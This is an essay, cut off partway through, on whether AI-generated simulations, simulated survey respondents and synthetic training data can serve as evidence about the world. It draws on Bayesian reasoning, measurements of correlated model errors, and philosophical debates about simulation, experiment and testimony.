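# AI-Generated Simulations and Synthetic Training Data as Evidence About the World

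## What are synthetic data and AI simulations, and what makes something evidence?

Synthetic data come from an automated procedure rather than from observing the world or asking people about it. The procedure is usually a generative model, a program that learns the patterns in a body of data and produces new items resembling it, such as text, images or video. Social scientists prompt these models to answer questionnaires in place of people, robotics teams test robots in generated scenes, and companies that build language models train new ones partly on text that older ones wrote. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, stress that "synthetic" describes how data were produced and does not mean "fake". For example, a proof that a program wrote and a proof checker accepted is both synthetic and correct.

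Difficulty arises when someone uses such an output to learn about the world. A generated survey answer looks just like one a person gave, but whether we can learn from it what people think depends on how it was produced and on what counts as evidence.

### How models produce text, and how the text returns to training

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the token that came next in existing text gets a higher probability. Developers look for the parameters θ that maximise the average of log π_θ(y | x), where x is the text so far, y is the continuation found in the data, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that continuation. The formula does not take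 into account whether y is true. A model trained on many correct sentences about the boiling point of water will give high probability to more of them, but only because people wrote the sentences it was trained on.

To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the function again on the longer text, so one prompt can yield many different outputs. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. Image and video generators use different methods, but they also fit a distribution to recorded examples and then draw from it at random.

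Developers deliberately feed these outputs back into training on a very large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the data behind a language model with 400 billion parameters. The data firm DatologyAI assembled a mix of 20 trillion tokens for the model and generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens in the process. About 6.5 trillion of those were rewritten web documents, and roughly 800 billion were computer code.

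Developers also use model outputs at later stages of training. In rejection sampling, the current model generates several answers to a problem, an automatic check such as a unit test filters out the failures, and developers train the model on the rest. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the result of the check directly to update the model's parameters, making outputs that score above a baseline more probable and the others less probable. Li and colleagues count the retained outputs as synthetic data even when people wrote the problems.

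Generated text can also end up in training data without anyone choosing to include it. People publish it on the web, crawlers collect it along with everything else, and developers refresh their training corpora from newer crawls, as the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes for a recent Korean model. Under some conditions, this recycling degrades later models, a process called model collapse.

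### What ties an output to the world

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, compares two ways the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" might be produced. In one, it comes from a calibrated laboratory assay, with logs, reference standards and later checks that can expose a mistake. In the other, a model working from text alone writes it because such numbers fit the genre. The sentence has the same meaning and truth conditions in both cases. But if the amount of lead in the sample doubled, only the assay's reading would change.

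Reynolds calls an output "answerable" to its subject to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect whether the system produces, keeps or withdraws the output. The outputs of text-trained models are partly answerable because people had already corrected many of the texts in the training data. But new facts can't affect those outputs unless someone connects the model to a sensor, a search tool or a test. This distinction between past corrections and access to new facts is useful for comparing different kinds of generated material.

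The oldest kind is the output of a hand-written simulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes a program that takes the state of a system at one moment, calculates the next state from rules, and repeats. The rules may be physical equations, as in a simulated storm, or instructions for individual agents. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, households on a chessboard moved whenever too few of their neighbours belonged to their own group. Integrated boards became fully segregated even when each household had only a mild preference for neighbours of its own group. Established theory and measured starting conditions connect a good simulator of this kind to the system it represents, and critics can read and dispute its rules. But the connection is looser than it may appear, because some rules are simplifications. Climate modellers, for example, cannot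 calculate individual clouds on a coarse grid, so they use a simplified relation between average humidity and average cloudiness.

A learned world model gets its rules from recordings. For instance, developers might train a program on driving video until it can predict the next frames for a given turn of the steering wheel. Nobody wrote the rules it learns, and they are hard to read. The recordings are the model's only connection to the real world, and that connection is weaker where recordings are sparse, which in driving is especially true of crashes.

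Simulated respondents are language models prompted to answer as a particular person or kind of person would. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the two common methods. A researcher may give the model a list of traits, such as age, gender and education, and ask how someone like that would respond, or may supply one individual's earlier survey answers and interview transcripts to build a "digital twin". The twin is tied to a real person's record, while a respondent built from traits is based only on whatever the training text contained by and about people with those traits.

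Restatements of real documents are the most common kind of synthetic data in language model training. Their connection to the world is unusually plain because anyone can compare the rewritten version with its source. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text. A restatement can repeat its source's errors and add new ones.

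Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, vary in how easily their results can be checked. If a trace ends in a program, tests can reveal mistakes in it, but a forecast about an election ten years away can't be checked against the outcome until then. Even tests usually check only the final result, not each step that led to it.

The synthetic data at the far end are freely invented. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* mentions two pipelines for synthetic data, one starting from existing documents and one from topics. In the second, the only support for the facts is the generator's training. In *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, Offenhuber (2025) discusses data that are not meant to describe anything. Microsoft's Face Synthetics dataset, for example, consists of rendered characters with random features, expressions and lighting, and developers can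 train face recognition on it without using photographs of real people. If a vision system fails on people wearing hats, developers add hats to the training images. The images only need to help the system do better on real faces.

### Evidence as a change in probability

The Bayesian definition of evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, is short. An observation E is evidence for a hypothesis H if learning E raises the probability of H. This happens exactly when E is more probable if H is true than if H is false. The ratio of those two probabilities, P(E | H) / P(E | not H), is the likelihood ratio, and it gives the size of the change:

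odds of H after E = odds of H before E × likelihood ratio

where the odds of H are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves everything where it was. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by ten.

On this view, evidence is relative to what someone already believes. Someone who has read a news article learns nothing about its subject from a faithful restatement, though others may learn a lot. Some statisticians dislike this dependence on prior belief and measure support for one hypothesis over another by the likelihood ratio alone. This disagreement matters little for judging generated output, because both approaches require the likelihood ratio, which is usually missing.

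When the evidence comes from a model, E is the event that this model, given this prompt, produced this output. The same event can bear on quite different hypotheses. Suppose a model, asked for literature on some subject, prints a citation with two surnames, a year and a plausible title. If the model prints citations about as readily for papers that do not exist as for papers that do, the likelihood ratio is near 1 and the output is almost no evidence about whether the paper exists. It is somewhat better evidence about the training data, which must have contained many citations of that form. It is also excellent evidence about the model. If a librarian finds that no such paper exists, this one output proves that the model can invent references.

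An output may be evidence about the world, the training data or the model itself, and strong evidence about one need not be strong evidence about another. Offenhuber notes that even data that refer to nothing in the outside world still refer to the model that generated them.

Evidence about a model can sometimes be indirect evidence about the world. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) considers theories on which nobody could learn a certain language pattern without some built-in constraint. If a model without the constraint learns the pattern, that may be a counterexample, even if the model doesn't resemble a human brain. According to the paper, the learning scenario must also be credible, and researchers must spell out the theory that links the model's behaviour to human language. If the model was trained on far more text than any child hears, critics could object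 that its success doesn't show that a child could learn the pattern.

### One answer, and then ten

Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.2 before anyone consults a model, and earlier tests have shown that the model outputs "true" for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If the model outputs "true" for this claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. The odds rise from 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of about 0.43.

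Of a thousand such claims, 200 are true, and the model accepts 180 of them. The other 800 are false, and the model accepts 240 of those. Of the 420 claims it accepts, 180 are true, or 43%. The model's answer is evidence because it more than doubles the probability that a claim is true, from 20%, but the claim is still more likely false than true.

Now suppose someone asks the model ten times and gets "true" every time. For most models, it would be a gross mistake to treat the ten answers as independent pieces of evidence. Doing so would multiply the odds by 3 ten times, or by 59,049 in total, which would bring the odds to about 14,762 to 1 and the probability to more than 0.999.

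The reason is that the 30% is an average over false claims, so two very different models could have the same rate, and a test that asks each question once cannot distinguish them. One model might answer "true" at random 30% of the time on every false claim. Asking that model ten times would help a lot, because ten wrong answers in a row would be very rare. Another might always answer "true" to 30% of the false claims and always answer "false" to the rest. If this second model is just as consistent on true claims, asking it ten times doesn't help, because it accepts the same 240 false claims every time and the probability stays at 0.43.

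Philosophers worked out the logic for human experts long before language models. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. When a second source Y agrees with a first source X, the likelihood ratio gets an extra factor:

P(Y agrees | X believes H, H true) / P(Y agrees | X believes H, H false)

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. Someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong, adds nothing either. Barnett's test in *Belief Dependence* is whether you could have predicted the agreement with certainty. If so, the shared opinion counts once. In Barnett's example, one person sexes chickens by their head movements and millions do it by their strut, and both methods are 90% reliable. If the millions call a chicken male and the one person calls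 it female, the larger number of people should carry no extra weight, because the disagreement is between two equally reliable methods.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey, whose case Barnett discusses, points out that a student who considers whether a classmate is reliable before copying their exam answer has contributed a judgement that carries some weight. That seems right, but it is of little help to someone who only generates ten samples, because generating the tenth involves no judgement about whether the first is reliable.

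Researchers can measure how close real models come to the second, repetitive type. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 openly available models 529 questions that people can only answer by rough estimation, and collected about 350 answers per model and question, 2.51 million in all. They split each error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to a question and a part specific to the single answer. For the typical model, the shared part made up 0.906 of the variance. The remaining errors are independent, as one would expect from random sampling, so averaging removes them but leaves the shared error unchanged.

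A standard formula turns such a correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent answers:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.906, thirty answers provide about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. In the experiment, the average of thirty answers had a median of 1.7% less error than a single answer. If the answers had shared no error, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%. Raising the temperature changed the error of the average by about 1% at most. The formula is for averages of numbers, so it applies only roughly to yes-or-no answers. In the worked example, it implies that ten answers of "true" would raise the probability from 0.43 to about 0.45.

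These were small and medium-sized models with extended reasoning switched off, and the correlation will differ elsewhere. Voting over repeated attempts does improve accuracy on problems with a definite answer, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Even there, correlation greatly reduces the value of repeated attempts. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, calculates that at a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent ones. The paper also tested telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt, which was expected to make the errors less alike, but this did not work.

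Asking different models helps more, but their errors still overlap. In the estimation experiment, the errors of different models correlated at 0.591, so thirty answers, each from a different model, would carry about as much information as 1.65 independent answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten models that grade other models' answers and found that a unanimous verdict carried about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that such correlations do not reveal their cause. Training on similar text, misleading questions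 or mistakes in the answer key would all produce them, although an audit of their data suggested that the key was not the main source.

Repeated sampling is still useful for learning about the model. Ten samples are ten observations of which answers it tends to give and how much those answers vary. But they may provide little more evidence about the claim itself than a single sample would.

### Why the label "hypothesis" matters

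A hypothesis is a claim to be tested. It can come from a theory, a dream or a language model, and its origin need not support it. Evidence raises or lowers the probability of a hypothesis. A single output can provide both, because its content is a claim to test, and the fact that a model with a known record produced it may be a reason to believe that claim. Philosophers of science dispute whether simulations can ever supply evidence or only hypotheses.

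The Bayesian definition on its own is too generous to guide research practice, since an output with a likelihood ratio of 1.01 counts as evidence. A researcher needs to know whether anyone has measured the ratio for this model on this kind of question. The 90% and 30% in the worked example had to come from testing the model on claims whose truth people had established by other means. Without such a test, the user doesn't know how much the model's output should change their beliefs.

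The label then determines how the output may be used. Hullman and colleagues separate exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing, from confirmatory research, which tests them and must provide guarantees about error. Simulated respondents can be a source of hypotheses for exploratory research. A researcher can run a planned study on them to find a confusing instruction, guess the direction of an effect or choose among several designs, and then recruit people. Treating the simulated answers as findings is harder to justify, because a good match with human answers in one study does not rule out systematic bias in the next. Generating more answers does not remove that bias. Ten thousand simulated answers yield a very small margin of error around the model's average answer, but that average may be far from the public's.

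Offenhuber observes that data must also be traceable to their origin to serve as evidence, whereas people judge synthetic training data by how the trained model performs on real cases. The same file can pass one test and fail the other. For example, researchers have generated brain scans showing rare tumours, because real ones are scarce, and used them to train a model that recognises real tumours. That is a sensible use, and tests on real scans can show whether it worked. But counting the tumours in the generated scans would not show how common they are in patients, because the count would reflect only what the researchers had asked the generator to produce.

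## Does a simulation or a generative model yield evidence or only hypotheses?

Philosophers of science debated this question about computer simulations before generative models made it pressing. A weather forecast seems to be a good reason to change one's mind about tomorrow, even though the program only takes measurements of recent weather and calculates what its equations imply. Some philosophers conclude that its output is only a prediction, which tomorrow's thermometer readings will support or refute. Others rank simulations with experiments. Much of this debate carries over to generative models, though it may matter that nobody wrote down the rules these models follow.

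### The sceptical argument

Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, argues that a run of a simulation is an argument in the logician's sense, a set of premises that lead to a conclusion. The paper's main example is a piece of gum hanging by a thread from the ceiling. Something pushes it at regular intervals, and friction slows it down. If φ is the angle between the thread and the vertical, the gum obeys the equation

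φ″ = −(g/l) sin φ − (γ/m) φ′ + (f₀/ml) cos(ωt)

where φ′ is the angular velocity, φ″ the angular acceleration, g the strength of gravity, l the length of the thread, m the mass of the gum and γ the strength of the friction, while f₀ and ω describe the push. For some values of these quantities there is no exact solution on paper, so a program works forward in short time steps of length Δt. Beisbart reconstructs the run like this:

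1. At the start, the gum hangs at a certain angle.
2. At the start, it has a certain angular velocity.
3. At each step, the new angle is the old angle plus Δt times the old velocity.
4. At each step, the new velocity is the old velocity plus Δt times the acceleration given by the equation.
5. Therefore, at the later times, the gum has the following angles and velocities.

Suppose there is no push or friction, g/l is 10, the gum starts at rest at 0.1 radians, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. After one step, the angle is still 0.1 and the velocity is about −0.1. After two steps, the angle is about 0.09. Anyone who accepts the first four lines must accept the fifth, apart from rounding errors, which Beisbart handles by adding "approximately" to the conclusion.

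The sceptical argument builds on this picture:

1. A simulation derives the consequences of its assumptions, which are its equations and starting values.
2. Those consequences contain no information about the world that was not already in the assumptions.
3. To get new evidence about the world, someone has to bring in information from outside the assumptions, as observers and experimenters do.
4. So the result of a simulation is a prediction, and it needs evidence like any other prediction.

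Beisbart defends the first premise and a version of the third. In an experiment, somebody sets up the system of interest and observes it, whereas nobody who simulates a fluid has observed that fluid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Beisbart and John Norton among the opponents of the view that simulations are experiments. Beisbart still thinks people can learn from simulations. People do not know everything that follows from what they know, so they can learn a lot from a valid argument, especially one too long to work through by hand.

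The first premise fits the gum better than it fits a climate model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modellers usually compromise between the equations that best describe the system and those a computer can handle. They sometimes pick equations whose errors cancel those introduced by dividing time and space into steps. Then they adjust the model and the method of calculation together until the whole works. People then trust the result partly because the whole program has done well against data, not because each premise has independent support. Grünke (2022), in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, concludes that the argument view describes well how simulations function but cannot by itself explain how scientists gain new knowledge from them.

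### Do experiments have an advantage because of what they are made of?

Stephen Norton (not the Norton who wrote with Beisbart) and Frederick Suppe took the opposite position in 2001. They held that simulations can justify beliefs about the world because they are literally experiments, provided that certain formal relations hold between the computer, the model and the real system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that few real simulations would meet these conditions, because nearly all of them use idealisations and approximations.

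Simulators study a stand-in for the thing they want to know about, but experimenters can do this too. Mendel bred peas to learn about heredity in general, and Galileo used inclined planes to learn about falling bodies. In both cases somebody had to argue that the results would carry over. Isabelle Peschard answers that an experiment on worms at least teaches us about worms first, whatever we go on to infer about other animals. People who simulate a storm, by contrast, aren't trying to learn about the computer.

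Francesco Guala and Mary Morgan, who work on the philosophy of economics, argued that experiments have an advantage over simulations because they share the material of the world they study. The people in an economics experiment are the same kind of thing as the people in a real market, while a simulated market resembles a real one only in form. Morgan concluded that inferences from experiments are therefore better justified.

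Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, tests this idea on a famous experiment in evolution. In 1988 Richard Lenski's group founded twelve identical populations of *E. coli* from a single cell, kept them in identical flasks and let them evolve. By 2010 the populations had passed 50,000 generations. Researchers have drawn two quite different conclusions from the experiment.

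After 10,000 generations, the mutation rate in three of the populations had risen about a hundredfold. The researchers traced the rise to genes that disable DNA repair, which had spread because they happened to be in the same genomes as useful mutations. They inferred that the same thing might happen in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella* outside the laboratory. This inference relies on shared material, because the bacteria in the flasks are close relatives of the ones outside.

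The other concerns the fossil record. In one population, the average cell size stayed the same for 300 generations, grew by over 25% in the next 100, and then stayed the same for another 300. The researchers explained the jumps by rare beneficial mutations that swept through the whole population, and suggested that such sweeps might also explain sudden changes among fossils. The inference requires that the ancient populations lived in a constant environment and had few beneficial mutations, but they could be almost any kind of organism, however distantly related to *E. coli*. So even when a conclusion comes from a physical experiment, it may not depend on the material used.

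Shared material is also not enough to make a simulation an experiment on its target. An engineer who simulates a new silicon device on an ordinary computer is using silicon to study silicon, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the simulation is still not an experiment on the device. We can also learn more about the orbits of the planets from a good simulation of the solar system than from any experiment.

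Parke accepts that experiments often have an advantage. When researchers know little about how a new combination of drugs acts in the body, they should trust trials on mice or volunteers over a simulated body. Parke also accepts that people know how to build good simulations only because of earlier observations and experiments. But how much a study can show depends on what people already know about the object studied and its similarity to the target, not on whether the study is called an experiment or a simulation.

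Morgan also argued that experiments can confound researchers, while simulations can only surprise them. The modeller has set the limits of the model, so anyone can in principle trace an unexpected result back to the model's assumptions. Parke replies with a case from Avida, a program in which small self-copying programs compete for computing time and evolve. The researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they ran a copy of each new mutant in a separate test environment and killed every mutant that did better there. The population kept adapting anyway, because it had evolved programs that performed worse when given the test's inputs and so were not killed.

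That is a real surprise, but Adrian Currie has defended a version of Morgan's claim that is consistent with it. For Currie, experiments can surprise us in a distinctive way because they bring theory into contact with the world. The Avida result corrected the researchers' beliefs about Avida, but it could not have corrected a false belief about bacteria, because Avida contains no bacteria. A simulation built on a mistaken theory of bacteria would reproduce the mistake, even if its results often surprised people.

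### Evidence that other evidence exists

Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, tries to accommodate both sides by arguing that a simulation result can be higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence for a hypothesis exists. For example, a reliable pathologist's verdict gives a patient good evidence that a tumour is benign, even if the patient has not seen the tissue and could not interpret it, because the verdict shows that there is medical evidence for that conclusion. A simulation result can likewise stand in for the observations and theory that went into the model, which the user may not have or may not understand.

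Parker sets a demanding standard for whether such evidence can give people new knowledge. Knowledge is "genuinely new" only if what the person already knew did not justify it. If you know that you are 1.8 metres tall and weigh 75.5 kilograms, and you know the formula for body mass index, working out that yours is 23.3 gives you no genuinely new knowledge. That knowledge may still be "psychologically new", because you had not thought of it.

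Parker contrasts a simulation that gives its user new evidence with one that draws out what its user's knowledge already implied. Sam, a meteorologist, helps a city issue heat warnings using a national forecasting system that somebody else built. Records show that its two-day forecasts of the city's summer highs are nearly always within a few degrees. When it predicts 41 °C, Sam gains genuinely new knowledge, or at least strong evidence, because Sam has neither the recent measurements nor all the specialist knowledge that went into the model. Sarah, an astrophysicist, wants to know whether an undiscovered planet could explain an odd regularity in the orbits of icy bodies beyond Neptune. She simulates the effect of various planets, using equations she already has good reason to believe, and finds that some of them would produce the regularity. This result was already implied by what she knew,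 but it is psychologically new to her, and she should still become more confident of it.

The sceptical argument therefore goes too far, because its second premise can be true while its conclusion is false for most actual people. An ideal scientist who knew everything in a field, and everything that follows from it, would learn nothing from a simulation. But the knowledge in a climate model is spread over many specialists, and perhaps none of them could have predicted the result.

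Parker cautions that scientists are often in a worse position than Sam, since they lack the data to test how reliable a simulation is on the questions they care about. Parker also cautions that the line between the two sorts of evidence is not sharp. The reading on a bathroom scale seems to be direct evidence of someone's weight, yet it could also count as evidence of something further back in the causal chain, such as how far a plate inside the scale has moved. One of Parker's suggestions is that the term fits best where a result comes from inference or calculation, as a pathologist's verdict does.

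The idea applies to generative models too. Suppose a language model searches public DNA databases and reports a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. The sequences were already in the databases, so the report is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that records biologists already hold point to such a system. They can then check the records themselves. If the model also suggests what the system does, and the records don't settle whether it is right, that suggestion is a hypothesis to test in the laboratory, even though the sequences are real. A team that had already found the system would learn little from the report.

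### The broken pot

Khosrowi and Finn's *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?* starts from IberianVoxel, a real system that completes broken Iberian pottery as three-dimensional models. One neural network generates shapes, and another learns to distinguish them from scans of real pots, which pushes the first to produce more convincing ones. Archaeologists judged that the system could produce a correct Iberian style from a fragment, and rated its reconstructions between "Good" and "Very Good". Those ratings show that the reconstructions looked right to experts, but they are weaker evidence that a particular lost handle had the shape the system gave it.

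The thought experiment therefore assumes a better system, AlphaPot. Its makers train it on a very large collection of scans. They remove parts of some scans digitally, or break real pots and scan them again, and train the model to restore the whole. AlphaPot does well on pots that are new to it but whose original form is known. Then archaeologists give it a damaged pot whose missing pieces nobody has found. It produces a plausible and detailed reconstruction, with features that would help an expert tell when and where the pot was made.

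If the reconstruction is only a hypothesis, it gives archaeologists a reason to look for further evidence of the pot's shape. If it is evidence, they can use it at once to infer other things, such as whether two communities traded with each other. Khosrowi and Finn see no difference in principle between the two. They ask whether the reconstruction starts out with little support or with enough to support further inferences. They find it uninteresting that the reconstruction could slightly raise the probability of some claim, because nearly anything could. They compare it with things historians already accept, such as an intact and very similar pot from the same layer of the same site, or the judgement of an expert who has studied many pots.

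They say the output of a well-tested AlphaPot is at least higher-order evidence in Parker's sense. Archaeologists who lack the scans or cannot interpret them can learn from it what the scans imply about this pot.

Khosrowi and Finn's more ambitious claim rests on a difference between generative models and simulators. People who build a climate model put in equations they already understand, but there are no accepted equations for the "grammar" of Iberian pottery, the regularities that link the shape of a rim to the shape of a base. Training has to produce a representation of pots that lets the model fill the gaps correctly, and people may never have thought of that representation. Sam could in principle have learned the forecasting system's physics from the specialists who built it, but no specialist could teach anyone the grammar that AlphaPot has extracted, and even an archaeologist with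 every scan might be unable to find it. Khosrowi and Finn call the result synthetic evidence, which gives new knowledge to people who could not have drawn the same inference from the same data.

Whether AlphaPot created the pattern or merely reported one that was already in the scans depends on what a pattern is, and they distinguish two views. On the "ontic" view, a pattern consists of facts about the world and exists whether or not anyone notices it. On the "epistemic" view, a pattern comes into existence when someone sorts things into kinds, describes them in abstract terms and works out how the descriptions fit together. If the epistemic view is right, a generative model can create a pattern, which a simulator does not do. They add that this is compatible with realism, because the new pattern may represent a real one that already existed.

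This part of the argument seems less important than they suggest. For an archaeologist who wants to know the shape of a handle, it doesn't matter whether AlphaPot created a pattern or found one, provided that the handle is right. Parker's own example also makes the category seem less new. A good pathologist recognises patterns in tissue that the patient could never learn to see, and Parker still classes the verdict as higher-order evidence. AlphaPot differs in that perhaps no human has its skill. That makes its output more valuable, because nobody else can supply it, but also harder to check, because no colleague can give a second opinion on the same scans.

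Khosrowi and Finn limit their claim, at least for now, to the reconstruction of the past, and they say historians would still have to interpret synthetic evidence and put it in context, as they do with any other kind. They also list strengths that a well-built system might have. It could draw on more data than a person can survey, pick up patterns too faint or fine-grained for the eye, depend less on existing theories of what pots should look like, and fit relationships too complex for a simple rule. Any of these strengths can become a fault. A model that ignores theory, for instance, may rely on features that archaeologists have good reason to disregard.

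Two further features on the list are more useful because archaeologists can act on them. The model learns a distribution of shapes, so they can generate many reconstructions of the same pot. If the handle is the same in nearly all of them and the rim is different each time, they should trust the rim less than the handle. The same input also usually gives nearly the same output, so they can change the input or the training data and see how the result changes.

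### Three objections

AlphaPot uses a scan of the damaged pot as well as the scans of other pots in its training data. The scan of the damaged pot adds new information about that pot, just as this morning's measurements add new information to a weather model. Critics can still insist that all the information was in the training data, and the data processing inequality, a theorem by which processing data cannot add information about their source, seems to support them. But apart from overlooking the new scan, their objection shows only that an ideal reasoner with all the scans would have no use for AlphaPot, and archaeologists are not ideal reasoners. The objection does imply that no model can recover a feature, such as a repair that the owner once made to the lost handle, if neither the surviving fragment nor the other pots contain any clue to it.

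Using a generative model's output as evidence can lead researchers to count old evidence twice. Suppose an archaeologist thinks there is a 50% chance that a broken pot came from a certain workshop. The pot resembles an intact one from that workshop, which multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the probability to 80%. AlphaPot then reconstructs the missing handle in the workshop's style. If the archaeologist treats this as independent evidence of the same strength, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if AlphaPot produced that handle because the intact pot was in its training data, the archaeologist has counted the same pot twice, and the probability should have stayed at 80%.

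Khosrowi and Finn note in a footnote that their position raises a version of the problem of old evidence. In Bayesian theory, a fact that someone is already certain of cannot raise the probability of anything. Yet scientists do become more confident in a theory when they discover that it explains a fact they have long known. The same problem arises in Parker's example of Sarah, who knew about the odd orbits before she found that a planet would explain them. Some philosophers would have her ask how much the orbits would have raised her confidence if she had not already known about them. Others treat the discovery of the connection as the new evidence. On either approach she can correct her confidence, but she should do so only once. An archaeologist could apply the same rule by removing the intact pot from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether the handle changes. If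 it stays the same, other pots must support it too.

The strongest objection is that accuracy on known pots may not carry over to unusual ones. Parker defines reliability relative to a domain, and notes that the domain can be very narrow. A forecasting system might predict next-day temperatures very accurately at Heathrow over one year, but much less accurately across all the major airports of Europe over five. Suppose AlphaPot correctly restores 950 of 1,000 test pots, but only 4 of the 20 that are of rare types. Its accuracy is then 95% overall and 20% on rare types. Archaeologists may not know which figure applies to a given pot, because the pieces that would show its type are missing.

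The kind of mistake the model makes also matters. A model trained mostly on ordinary pots will tend to complete a damaged pot as an ordinary one. If it would have produced the same ordinary handle whether the lost one was ordinary or strange, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the reconstruction is almost no evidence about which it was. Unusual finds would often change what historians believe, for example by revealing a trade route that nobody suspected. To find out how well AlphaPot handles them, its makers could leave all the pots of one type or from one site out of training, then test it on those. Good results would be a reason to trust it on new kinds of pots, though it could still fail on a type that nobody has ever dug up.

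Historians often learn most from the places where a record contradicts itself. In *From Archives to Algorithms*, Skarpelis (2026) discusses the trial in the early 1940s at which the Nazi party considered expelling the racial psychologist Ludwig Ferdinand Clauss for employing Margarete Landé, whom the regime classified as Jewish. Clauss argued that her background made her uniquely able to do the research. The files thus show that the regime's racial science relied on someone it considered inferior, a contradiction it would not have admitted openly. This contradiction is evidence about the past because the files remain tied to real people and events. Skarpelis argues that synthetic data lack this tie, and that an anomaly in them points to the limits of the model or to its training data. By the same reasoning, an archaeologist can treat an odd mark on a real pot as a clue to what happened to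 the pot, but should first suspect that AlphaPot introduced any odd mark on the reconstructed part.

### Is AI output a kind of testimony?

Parker's model case is a pathologist talking to a patient, which raises the question of whether people should trust AI output as they trust an expert's word. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that we are entitled to believe what others tell us without first proving that they are reliable, unless we have reason to doubt it. Beisbart has extended this idea to simulations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Symons and Ramón Alvarado reply that simulations lack the features that would justify such trust. For example, other researchers often have difficulty reproducing simulation results.

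Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, considers whether present-day AI systems give testimony. On most accounts, testimony requires an intention to communicate, and Bell assumes that current AI systems have no intentions, so strictly speaking their output is not testimony. Some philosophers respond by changing the concept. Ori Freiman speaks of "AI-testimony", and Rico Hauswald redefines epistemic authority so that machines can have it. Bell doubts that new definitions help much with the questions people face, such as which of two disagreeing systems to believe. Bell instead proposes modelling an AI system as a human testifier, as scientists use one system to model another. This involves noting where the two are alike and where they differ, and transferring only the conclusions that depend on the likenesses.

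This approach suits AlphaPot well. An archaeologist can ask how often AlphaPot has been right about similar pots, just as a patient can ask how often a pathologist has been right about similar tumours. Other reasons for trusting a pathologist do not apply to AlphaPot. A pathologist who sees something strange may say so and send the sample to a colleague, and a careless pathologist risks their career. AlphaPot will complete a strange pot as readily as an ordinary one unless its makers have built in some warning. Archaeologists therefore have to rely more on its test results than patients do on a pathologist's record, and they have a reason not to extend Burge's default trust to it.

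### Synthetic data as interventions

Offenhuber regards some synthetic data, such as a training image to which developers have added a hat, as an intervention made to change how a model behaves. Most of this debate assumes that an output is a claim that may be true or false, but an image like this is not a claim about anything. Wildly varied and even impossible images may even work better for training, because real scenes may then fall within the range of variation the model can already handle.

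This argument does not apply to everything called synthetic. Offenhuber distinguishes four types. Algorithmic data come from a simulation or formula and serve as an idealised case for comparison. Obfuscated data are real records, such as census returns, to which statisticians have added noise to protect privacy. A third type imitates or combines existing datasets, and the fourth consists of training examples invented from scratch. The argument is mainly about the last two. A census with added noise still describes the population, since each record started with a real person and statisticians can calculate how much they have obscured.

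AlphaPot is trained on artificial fractures and then used to reconstruct damaged pots. Its makers do not claim that any pot ever broke in the way these fractures show, and the fractures are good if they make the model better at restoring pots. But when the trained model reconstructs a damaged pot, archaeologists want to know whether the pot looked like that. In Offenhuber's terms, the demand to correspond to the world has moved from the data to the trained model.

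Somebody still has to compare the model with the world, and Offenhuber describes how easily people can skip that step. Developers check a model against answers they call "ground truth." The term originally meant going to a place to see whether an aerial image was right. Now it often means whatever labels a dataset has, and other models frequently supply those labels, too many for anyone to verify in detail. If AlphaPot's makers tested it only on pots that another model had generated, they would learn how well the two models agree. They would need real pots whose original shape they knew to learn whether the artificial fractures had helped.

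## Can generating data create information?

The objection that a model's output contains nothing that wasn't already in its training data rests on a theorem from information theory. The theorem is true, but the program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and beat a champion chess program, so it seems to have gained something its makers never gave it.

### The data processing inequality

Shannon measured information as a reduction in uncertainty. The entropy of an unknown quantity X, written H(X), is 3 bits if X has eight equally likely values, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. The mutual information between X and some data D is the average amount by which learning D reduces that uncertainty:

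I(X; D) = H(X) − H(X | D)

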